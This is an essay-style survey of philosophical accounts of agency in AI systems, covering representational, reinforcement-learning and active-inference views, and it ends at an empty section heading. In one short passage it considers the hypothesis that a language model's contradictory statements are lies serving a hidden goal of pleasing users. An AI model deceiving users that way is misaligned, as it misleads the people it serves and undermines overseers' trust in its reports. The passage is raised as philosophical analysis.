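# Do representations in AI systems amount to unconscious agency, or only to adaptive capability?

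## What is being asked

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or producing outputs. People have it, and on most views so do animals, but stones and rivers do not. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a thing needs to count as an agent, and artificial intelligence has given them new cases to consider. Some AI systems now have internal states that seem to represent their surroundings and the goal of a task, and they use software tools to change things outside themselves. On one view, such systems are agents, perhaps unconscious ones. On another, they have only adaptive capability, meaning that they change their outputs to keep performing well as conditions change but do nothing on their own behalf.

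Three cases illustrate the difficulty. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm again. A bacterium alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the source of the sugar. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. Given a text report that a web shop charges the wrong sales tax, the agent searches the shop's code, runs the tests, changes a line, runs the tests again and stops when they pass.

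All three adjust to what happens. The thermostat compensates if someone opens a window, and the agent tries a different change if its first one breaks another test. It is much less obvious which of them act. Ordinary speech is a poor guide because people readily see beliefs and desires even in animated objects on a screen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes.

Researchers draw the line for agency in different places. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, and learning from outcomes that differ from what the system expected. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has enough for them to call it a low-grade agent, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map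 of the room. The thermostat presumably belongs near the light switch and the bacterium near the larva. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set three conditions for what they call functional agency: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat. If an electrician wired it to the air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room instead of adapting.

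### Three questions and four answers

The question of whether the coding agent "is really an agent" combines at least three questions. Does it have any agency? If so, does that agency differ in kind from the agency of organisms? And is it without consciousness? Answering one leaves the others largely open. For instance, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, allow that systems built on language models may have some limited form of agency, but deny that consciousness would follow from it.

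The phrase "unconscious agency" can also refer either to a process outside the awareness of a being that has experiences, or to a process in a system that has none. A commuter who drives home by habit while thinking about dinner steers unconsciously in the first sense. If an AI system has no experience at all, "nonconscious" is the better word for its processes.

Philosophers have given roughly four answers.

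1. AI systems can have agency of the same sort as animals have. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes this line. It makes one property essential to every agent, natural or artificial: the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to model what would follow if it did one thing rather than another.
2. They have agency, but of a distinct kind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described language models as "intelligence-free" agents, able to act without being intelligent. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects the claim that they lack intelligence, questions whether they are agents, and argues for a narrower use of the word.
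3. They have adaptive capability only. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent, chiefly because it neither produces itself nor generates its own goals. Their name for it is "a library-that-talks".
4. There is no fact of the matter beyond useful description. This is the instrumentalism of Daniel Dennett, on which ascribing beliefs and goals is right when it predicts behaviour well. If the assumption that the coding agent wants the tests to pass predicts what it does next, nothing further has to be true for the ascription to be correct.

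Dennett's answer differs in kind from the others because it removes much of the point of asking whether the machine "really" has agency. Realists reply that goals and beliefs are internal states with the right contents, and that a system either has them or lacks them, however convenient it is to describe the system as having them. An instrumentalist can still treat the three cases differently, because talking about what the thermostat wants adds nothing to a description of its switch, whereas nobody could predict the coding agent's next edit from a description of its circuits.

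### What acting requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard view of agency to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The usual theory of such action is causal. When someone turns on a light because she wants to see and believes that the switch will help, her desire and belief cause the movement and make sense of it from her point of view. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has alerted him, but not intentionally. Many philosophers now add intentions to the theory as a further state that desires and beliefs cannot replace.

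The states have to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he has not acted. The same problem can arise in a machine. Suppose researchers find a state inside the coding agent that represents the goal of passing the tests, and the agent's edits serve that goal. The researchers would still have to show that the state causes the edits, and that it does so in the right way.

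Davidson thought that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because he thought having them requires linguistic competence. That requirement excludes bacteria and dogs, but it is less clear that it excludes a language model.

Many philosophers find the standard view too demanding as an account of all agency, partly because of bacteria. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, starts from a less demanding description, in which an agent is distinguishable from its environment, does something in that environment by itself, and does it according to some goal or norm. A bacterium meets this description when it swims up a chemical gradient, but not when it drifts in a current. It doesn't have to represent a goal, since the norm comes from its need to keep itself alive. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) builds a simple model of this idea by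 coupling a minimal metabolism to a mechanism that climbs chemical gradients.

This is known as minimal agency, though the name can mislead, because being clever is not enough for a machine to qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to sustain itself through its activity, which the bacterium does and present machines do not. The standard view requires contentful states and the minimal view requires a certain kind of organisation, so a system could have a good deal of one and none of the other.

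### Carrying information and using it

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be inaccurate, and is used by the system because of what it stands for. The use matters because many things carry information without being representations. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age, but the tree does not use it.

Butlin (2022) explains the difference in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with an example based on the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first this state only carries information. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever the state occurs. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, so the state now works as an indicator of them. For Dretske, this is enough for the bird to represent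 the pellets and for its pecking to be an action. His conditions for action are that an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, that the system learns to produce a behaviour when in that state, and that the correlation helps explain why it learned to.

The learning requirement rules out the thermostat, whose sensor correlates with temperature and causes a response only because a designer arranged it. It also seems to rule out the bacterium's inherited steering. Dennett objected that there is no obvious reason to treat learning as better than evolution or design here, and Butlin concedes that it is unsatisfying to reply simply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Under Dretske's test, systems that learn, which may include the coding agent, have a stronger claim to agency than the bacterium. The minimal view of Barandiaran and colleagues reverses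 that order, so the three cases do not lie on a single scale with the thermostat at the bottom and an agreed threshold further up.

An account of representation must also explain how a representation can be wrong. If flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do, one could take the state to mean "fly or bee", and it would never be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe the common solution, which is to appeal to function. On this view, the state represents flies because selection or learning favoured it for tracking flies. In a language model, training can provide this history. To represent "the tax rate is wrong", a pattern of activity in the coding agent must therefore do more than correlate with the rate being wrong. It must affect what the agent does next, and there must be grounds for calling it an error when the pattern occurs and the rate is fine.

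A system can meet all of Dretske's conditions without being an agent. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into a thousand categories. It learned to produce the label "panda" from internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, so it meets the conditions. But it pursues no goals, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

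### How a language model comes to be coupled to action

AlexNet lacks coupling to action, meaning a closed loop in which a system's outputs change its surroundings and those changes return as inputs. The thermostat has such a loop because the heating it switches on warms its own sensor, so coupling alone does not settle the question either.

A language model on its own has little of it. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Developers first adjust these weights so that the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. To produce text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the next input.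 Barandiaran and Almendros stress that the network stores nothing of its own between these steps. Implementations keep intermediate results to save time, but the text so far determines them. That text, called the context, is therefore the model's working memory.

A surrounding program turns this into an agent. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run the tests, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context as text. In the sales-tax case, the result might be an error message that names a file and a line. The model continues from there, perhaps with a request to open the file, and its later edit changes what the next test run will return. Miehling and colleagues write that the tools define both the actions the agent can take and the information it can get back. They also classify a language model's adaptation as contextual, meaning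 that a failed attempt changes the next one because it is now in the context, while the weights stay the same. Unless the agent saves notes, it does not retain what it learned after the task ends.

Training can change this loop. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For example, developers can let a model attempt many coding tasks and reward it when the tests pass. Butlin argues that this kind of history matters for agency. Running the tests before editing anything fixes nothing by itself and is useful only for what it makes possible later. A system that has come to run them for that reason is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, and on his account this sensitivity separates agents from classifiers like AlexNet. He sets aside biological accounts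 of minimal agency, so he does not address the objection that the machine has no goals of its own. A human chose the reward, and Chai and Railton observe that for now people mostly specify the goals of AI agents from outside.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Systems that learn from reward can choose their actions in two quite different ways. Under model-free control a system stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the method behind a well-known system that learned to play Atari video games, works like this. After each action it shifts the stored value in the direction of the error

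$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $Q(s, a)$ is the stored value of the action $a$ just taken in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed at once, $Q(s', a')$ is the value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ discounts what lies further off. If an action earns nothing itself but leads to a situation with good prospects, the error is positive and the action's value rises. Over many attempts, credit for a reward passes back along the chain of steps that led to it.

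Under model-based control, the system uses a model of its environment to predict the outcome of each available action, then chooses by comparing those outcomes. A model-free system can behave identically until something changes. Suppose the prize at the end of a familiar route becomes worthless. A model-free system keeps taking the route until further unrewarding trips lower its stored values, whereas a model-based system can drop the route as soon as it registers the change. Psychologists draw a similar line in animals between habitual action, which a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value, and goal-directed action, which the animal chooses for the outcome it expects. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, counts reinforcement-learning systems in general as minimal agents, and holds that those that search ahead with a model can do something that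 may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

### Two theories of mind in the background

Much of the dispute draws on two theories that cognitive scientists developed for brains and organisms. Predictive processing holds that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. In this theory, the predictions come from a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce the input. Active inference adds that an organism can also reduce the mismatch by acting to make the input fit the prediction. A defender of active inference would want to know whether the coding agent has a model of how its own actions change the code.

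Enactivism instead starts from living things and understands cognition as the activity of an embodied organism dealing with a world that matters to it. Many of its defenders doubt that internal representations explain much of this activity. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace its notion of autonomy to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, which holds that a living thing is a system that continually produces its own parts, as a cell produces its membrane. They add that later enactivists have extended that theory and perhaps departed from it. An enactivist would ask what, if anything, is at stake for the coding agent itself when the tests fail.

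## The representational view: a system that acts on represented goals is an agent

On the representational view, the coding agent counts as an agent if one internal state represents the goal of passing the tests, others represent the code and what an edit would do to it, and these states together produce the edit. Nothing has to be at stake for it when the tests fail. The same holds for any system that uses such states in this way, whether it is made of neurons or silicon chips.

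One of the better arguments for this view rests on how people explain failure. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for a bus that no longer runs. Waiting there cannot get her to the university, so either she is bad at choosing means to her ends or she misrepresents her situation. If she is otherwise sensible, she misrepresents it. The same reasoning applies to a dog searching for a bone that its owner has already taken away, so the argument doesn't depend on language.

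It seems to apply to the coding agent too. Suppose the web shop's code includes an old file of tax rates that the program no longer reads, and the agent carefully corrects the rate in that file. The edit is useless, but it would be right if the shop still used the file. Saying that the agent was wrong about the file explains the edit, and predicts that the agent will look elsewhere once it finds out that the file is unused.

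The argument has a premise that a sceptic can refuse, namely that the agent has ends and chooses means to them. Bielecka and Miłkowski also exempt simple tracking. A bacterium can succeed or fail at climbing a gradient without representing anything, and in their view representation becomes necessary where a system learns from its mistakes. (Some enactivists deny that basic minds have content at all, a denial that Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, considers too strong.)

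### Learning what an output is good for

Dretske's criterion, which the bird and its red pellets illustrated, addresses a puzzle about how a state's content could affect behaviour. The bird's visual state triggers pecking through nerve impulses, and those impulses would have the same effect whatever the state stood for. Dretske looks instead at how the state came to trigger pecking. If it had occurred in front of gravel while the bird was learning, no connection to pecking would have formed. What the state indicates therefore explains why it now causes pecking.

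This explanation doesn't refer to living cells, but Dretske still thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he believed that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks, and the existence of trained networks makes his view hard to defend.

Butlin's own complaint, as the case of AlexNet showed, is that trained networks pass Dretske's test too easily. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training data supply the correct answer for every input, so nothing follows from an answer except a correction. Reinforcement learning lets a system learn what its outputs lead to. Butlin accordingly defines an agent by two conditions:

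1. At least some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and a process that involves learning made them do so.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

The conditions have to work together. If an engineer programs a robot with an efficient route through one particular maze, the robot's moves are instrumentally useful, but it hasn't learned them. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best does learn from reward. But playing a machine doesn't change the situation, so the system has no new situation to exploit later, and Butlin does not generally count such systems as agents either.

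An imitator is a harder case. Suppose engineers record what a trained game-playing system does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The two networks now play identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because sensitivity to instrumental value shaped its learning directly and affected the copy only through the training data.

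This result is awkward for anyone who thinks agency depends on what happens inside a system when it acts. Butlin replies that such accounts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. He also argues from biology that natural selection gives the heart a function, so its pumping can go well or badly, but doesn't give it goals. Learning from reward over whole episodes gives an entire system a goal because it makes sequences of outputs better or worse. A system therefore remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, since its outputs still have the right learning history.

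On this account, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. A model learning to predict the next token in existing text cannot change what text comes next, so Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. In reinforcement learning on multi-step coding tasks, a model's outputs do affect what it encounters next. By his criterion, a coding agent trained this way has a much better claim to agency than the models he was discussing. The claim would be stronger for some outputs than others, because he makes an output's status depend on what caused it. An edit that merely reproduces what human programmers usually write would be closer to the imitator's button presses.

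### From reward to reasons

A system can meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency with little representation. Monte Carlo control, one method that meets them, plays through many complete episodes, records how much total reward followed each action in each situation, and averages the results. It never represents which situation an action leads to. The system has a goal in the sense that its history sets a standard for it, but nothing inside it has to represent that goal. An observer also can't simply infer the goal from the reward, because a trained system may not adopt its reward function as its goal, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.

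Systems that search forward with a model are closer to what the representational view describes. A simple one keeps two learned tables, one of the situation to expect after each action and one of the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Suppose going left yields 2 points and then nothing, while going right yields nothing at first but leads to a room where the next action can yield 10. Looking two steps ahead, the system compares 2 points with 10 and goes right. Butlin argues that such systems represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals, and so act for reasons.

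Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this view attributes reasons too readily. When a person reaches for a cup, representations in her motor system may help select the movement by its likely outcome, but she cannot reflect on or experience them. If calculating outcomes were enough, these processes would also count as acting for reasons. Dung holds that reasons must be reasons for the system itself. He proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether anything less would be enough. The two-table system has entries that favour going right, but no entry that represents the fact that they do.

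Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, attribute a form of intentionality even to systems that learn without explicit planning, comparing them to fast, automatic human thinking. The comparison helps only if fast human habits are themselves intentional, which is part of the dispute. It may be better to stop looking for a single threshold for agency. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that some purposive actions happen without awareness of reasons, while others happen because the agent is aware of them, and that the two kinds need different explanations. Forward search could then be enough for purposive action but not for the reflective kind that Dung has in mind.

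### What a language model's states could stand for

Language models don't store information in neat tables, so it is less obvious that their internal states represent anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main philosophical theories of content and ask what each would require of a model's activations, the patterns of activity inside the network as it processes text.

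Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents, roughly by making that thing more probable, as smoke does with fire. This requirement is easy to meet, and activations meet it. Researchers can often train a separate program, called a probe, to read facts about the subject of a text from the activations alone.

A probe might, however, find information that the model never uses. For example, if a network were trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, a probe could recover the moves from its activations and work out the position for itself, even if the network had no representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein adopt Jerry Fodor's causal requirements, which rule this out because the state must help produce the behaviour. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the output changes to match,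 and in the Othello network it did. Fodor also required that such states combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence for this is more mixed. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules, and some language models that have learned that A is B fail to conclude that B is A.

According to structural theories, representations have their content because the relations among them resemble those among the things they represent. A map represents a region because distances on the page correspond to distances on the ground. In language models, the relations among states for colour words partly correspond to the relations people perceive among colours. But many different things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which of them a state represents.

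Teleosemantic theories appeal to function, as in the case of the frog and the flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can stand in for natural selection because it retains the weights that reduce error. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutation is random, but they see no reason why this difference should matter to content. A critic may object that training selects only for predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting words about it, just as understanding physics helps someone complete sentences in a physics textbook. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a given state represents the tax rate or what people tend to write about tax rates.

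None of these theories requires a body or a metabolism, and if any of them is roughly correct, there is a fair case that language models have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein deal mainly with theories that explain content in physical terms, so their case does little to persuade someone who thinks content depends on conscious experience.

### Why acting is the harder half

A system could have all these representations and still have no beliefs or desires. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The two definitions depend on each other, and both require dispositions to act. A weather simulation may contain an excellent model of a storm but have no disposition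 to bring about rain or prevent it, and so no desire either way.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not think that producing only text is a serious obstacle to having beliefs and desires, because a person who lived entirely through text could still have them. Coding agents strengthen the case for agency. They break an objective into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when the plan fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes about the code and intends to do next.

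However, Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. The user sets the objective, and a session typically begins with no memory of earlier ones. The training that makes models helpful may instil only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, and there may be no clear order of priority among initial training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act, but they think realists about mental states are better placed than instrumentalists to answer the question, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings in full.

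*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency because they are not known to have mental states in the traditional sense. This inference is weak, since not knowing whether a system has beliefs is a reason to withhold judgment. The evidence about representational content also makes a flat denial harder to support.

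### A profile instead of a threshold

Dung scores systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. A system is minimally goal-directed if ascribing goals to it helps predict its behavior, and more so if it calculates the value of actions from the outcomes it represents. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out each step. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a criterion Dung takes from Butlin, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Intentionality is acting for reasons in Dung's demanding sense.

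On this account, a chatbot without tools has some goal-directedness, but no autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and no efficacy, because it only supplies text for someone else to act on. With its tools and loop, a coding agent would gain most in efficacy. It still waits for someone to assign a task, but may then run for many steps unaided.

One system counts as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. It may therefore be impossible to say whether a cat or a coding agent is more of an agent. The profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't show how much each dimension matters. The exception is minimal goal-directedness, which Dung considers necessary for agency.

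### When well-represented goals undo each other

So far each account has considered a system with one goal at a time. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, objects from within the representational view that realists have left out coherence. Instrumentalists get some of it automatically. For example, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention so that researchers can infer it from behaviour, which they can do only if the behaviour is fairly consistent. Realists assign content to individual internal states, which doesn't ensure that the states will work together.

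Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion. If food matters more to him one minute and reputation the next, each choice can defeat the purpose of the one before, so he needs a fairly stable way of trading the two off.

The coding agent could get into the same difficulty. Suppose it has two goals, to charge the correct tax and to keep the checkout page fast. The shop keeps tax rates in a cache, a temporary memory that is quick to read but sometimes leaves an old rate in use. When accuracy has priority, the agent removes the cache, so the page looks up the current rate every time and slows down. Speed then takes priority, so the agent restores the cache, and an old rate appears again. Each edit is based on an accurate representation of the code and a correct prediction of the edit's effect, and each achieves its immediate goal. Yet after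 twenty edits the shop is exactly as it was. Predicting the effects of each edit better would not help unless something also kept the relative importance of the two goals steady.

A thermostat with one setting can't defeat itself like this. The Atari player is also fairly safe, since the game score combines everything that counts into one number. Shea argues that the threat grows as the mechanisms for choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex. A system with more goals and more ways of pursuing them has more opportunities to undo its own progress, and it has more to lose when its plans are longer. To avoid this, it might assign stable weights to its goals, rank them, or keep to a plan until new evidence arrives. Shea doesn't require perfect coherence, since substantial incoherence is normal in people. He treats the sophistication of these mechanisms as another way in which a system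 can be more or less of an agent.

### One model, many characters

Language models may not meet this requirement, because the same model can act as a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in another, and a small change in wording can change its answers about what it believes. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses such inconsistency as an objection to ascribing beliefs to AI systems, though it treats whether they have belief-like states as largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein say instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires.

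They offer two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another session is writing. Alternatively, the model may have a single stable goal behind all its characters, such as pleasing the user, and its contradictory statements may be lies that serve that goal.

The first reply fits Shea's requirement quite well, because he objects to self-undermining action, not to mere variety. A tutor and a negotiator in separate conversations may disagree about everything without undermining each other's work. The candidate for agency is then the running session rather than the stored weights, and the test is whether the session keeps its priorities steady through one long task, including after a distracting message. A coding agent might pass this test on one task and fail it on the next. The drawback is that agents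 of this kind are short-lived and very numerous.

The second reply is harder to assess, because almost any output could please some user. Its defenders would need to predict which answers will change with the prompt and which will not. Goldstein and Levinstein propose a suitable kind of experiment, in which researchers vary the prompts and measure how consistent a model's strategy in a game remains.

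### Does a chess program qualify?

A chess program represents the board, predicts the replies to each move and picks the line with the best result. If this is enough to make it an agent, critics can fairly ask whether the word "agent" still distinguishes much.

Butlin doesn't count planning without learning as agency, so he would exclude a chess program that only searches a model of the game supplied by its programmers. A program that learned the game by reinforcement would qualify. Two equally strong programs could therefore differ in whether they are agents, as the game-player and its imitator did.

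Dung attributes minimal goal-directedness to the chess program, because ascribing to it the goal of capturing the queen helps to predict its moves, whereas supposing that a pocket calculator wants correct sums doesn't improve predictions of what it will do. This doesn't determine how the program scores on the other dimensions of agency. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reply that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of the conditions on representation to some degree, though less fully than language models do. Shea's requirement doesn't exclude the chess program either. Because winning is its one overriding goal, the program is easily coherent, and it scores low only on the sophistication of whatever keeps it coherent.

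Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, question whether such cases can be settled before someone chooses a frame of reference. They argue that each of the properties that Barandiaran and colleagues made essential to agency, including being distinct from an environment and acting by a norm, depends on that choice. This need not undermine realism, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and cars still have speeds. Once someone has specified whether the system is a set of weights or a running session, it is a matter of fact whether a state inside it represents a goal and causes the system's behavior.

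Anyone who still finds it absurd to call the chess program an agent has to name a further condition for agency that the program fails. One candidate is that an agent must represent itself as part of the world it acts on. The chess program's model contains pieces, squares and legal moves, but not the machine choosing among those moves.

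## The predictive-processing view: agency as control by a model of oneself in the world

On the predictive-processing view, an agent controls what happens to it by using a model of the world that includes itself. The chess program has no self-model, which is a good reason to doubt that it is an agent. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, hold that a creature's model must cover the internal state of its body, the position of its limbs and what it will sense when it moves. Even a simple animal can tell the effects of its own movements from outside events, because its nervous system uses signals about its motor commands to predict those effects. When a fish turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes, but the fish doesn't react as if its surroundings had moved.

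The animal doesn't have to reflect on itself or be conscious of having a model to do this. A machine could in principle have such a self-model too.

### Prediction error and free energy

In predictive processing, the brain predicts its input and uses the mismatch between predicted and actual input, called the prediction error, to correct its estimate of the world. The predictions come from a generative model with several levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. The brain also weights errors by how reliable it expects them to be, so a shape seen at dusk changes its estimate less than the same shape seen at noon.

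The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is much more general. It starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a narrow range of states. A human body is nearly always at about 37°C, so a reading of 10°C would be extremely improbable. The negative logarithm of an event's probability is its surprise, which has nothing to do with feeling surprised. Staying alive then means keeping surprise low. However, as Bruineberg explains in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, an animal's regulatory system cannot evaluate surprise directly and has to work with an estimate. The quantity it can reduce is variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

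$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here $o$ is what the organism senses and $s$ is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The generative model supplies $p(o,s)$, the probability of the two occurring together, and $q(s)$ is the organism's current estimate of the hidden state. The sum depends only on $p(o,s)$ and $q(s)$, so an organism could compute it. The right-hand side shows why this would be useful. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the estimate is from the best one the model allows given the sensation. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. The other term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise.

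Bruineberg mentions a lizard that seeks out a sunny rock in the morning. Suppose it sees a bright patch on a rock. Its model gives even odds that the rock is in the sun, and a probability of 0.8 that a sunny rock looks bright, compared with 0.2 for a shaded one. The bright patch therefore had a probability of 0.5, which is a surprise of 0.693 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the lizard sticks to even odds after seeing the patch, its free energy is 0.916 nats. If it raises its estimate that the rock is sunny to 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 0.693 nats, the lowest value any estimate can give.

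Perception can therefore reduce free energy only to the level of the surprise. To reduce the surprise itself, the lizard has to act. If its model gives warmth a probability of 0.9, being cold has a surprise of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ nats, however accurately the lizard perceives that it is cold, while being warm has a surprise of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats. The movement that gets it to warmth also works by prediction. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers came to treat motor commands as predictions of what the body will feel as it moves, which reflexes then make true.

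### Choosing between futures

Free energy depends on an actual observation, so it can't rank futures that have yet to happen. For this, active inference uses expected free energy, which scores each possible course of action $\pi$:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the outcomes that the organism predicts if it follows $\pi$. The part before the second minus sign is the expected surprise, measured against the outcomes the organism expects for a creature of its kind. The part after it is the expected information gain, or how much the outcome should change the organism's estimate of the hidden state. A course of action scores lower if it is likely to bring the outcomes expected for its kind of creature or to be informative, and the organism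 favours the one with the lowest score.

The lizard expects warmth with probability 0.9. It predicts that moving to the bright rock will bring warmth with probability 0.8, and that staying put will do so with probability 0.2. The expected surprises are:

$$\text{moving: } -0.8\ln 0.9 - 0.2\ln 0.1 = 0.545 \text{ nats}$$

$$\text{staying: } -0.2\ln 0.9 - 0.8\ln 0.1 = 1.863 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose the lizard can reliably tell from its temperature whether the place it has chosen gets the sun. The information gain then equals the lizard's uncertainty beforehand, which is 0.500 nats for both options because 0.8 against 0.2 is as uncertain as 0.2 against 0.8. Subtracting this gives a score of about 0.04 for moving and 1.36 for staying, so the lizard moves.

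The information term decides between options that are otherwise equal. Suppose another rock also offers warmth with probability 0.8, but gusts of wind determine whether the lizard feels warm, so the feeling gives it no information about the rock. That rock scores 0.545, and the lizard prefers the one it can learn from. A system that scored options only by the chance of warmth would rank the two rocks equally.

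### Where the 0.9 comes from

The 0.9 cannot be an ordinary forecast, since the lizard also predicts that it will probably stay cold if it does nothing. Bruineberg makes the same point with a man standing under a scalding shower. A scientist who only wanted the truth would conclude that the water was too hot and stop there. The man instead treats being scalded as so improbable that he has to change the world, so he turns the tap. In this comparison, the brain is a crooked scientist who has a stake in one theory, "I am alive", and manipulates the evidence to keep it true.

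The number therefore works like a desire. If it were 0.1, the two expected surprises would swap values, and the lizard would stay in the shade with the same beliefs about where the sun is.

Bruineberg answers that, for an animal, evolution and development set the number. Lizards that tolerated being cold all day presumably left fewer descendants. *Active inference goes to school* similarly identifies the expected states with the most probable ones given the organism's phenotype, meaning its bodily make-up and typical behaviour. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes the more specific expectations as serving the organism's basic expectation that it will go on existing. For instance, when blood sugar falls, the animal eats before the shortage becomes dangerous.

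In a machine, an engineer usually chose the preference. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, recommends active inference so that AI agents can learn without people continually designing rewards for them. Wen objects that proposals for agents that learn from their own experience still rely on such rewards. But replacing the reward with an expectation doesn't remove the problem. If a programmer typed in the simulated lizard's 0.9, the lizard is no more the source of its preference than the Atari player is of its score. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, most simulations up to that time also fixed in advance which courses of action the agent could consider.

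The coding agent's nearest equivalent to the 0.9 is its strong tendency to make tests pass, which comes from its developers and the user's request. The lizard didn't choose its goal either, so the outside origin of the coding agent's goal doesn't show that the goal isn't its own. But the lizard dies if its expectation of warmth stays false for long enough, and the coding agent has no comparable stake in whether the tests pass.

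### Learning by watching and learning by doing

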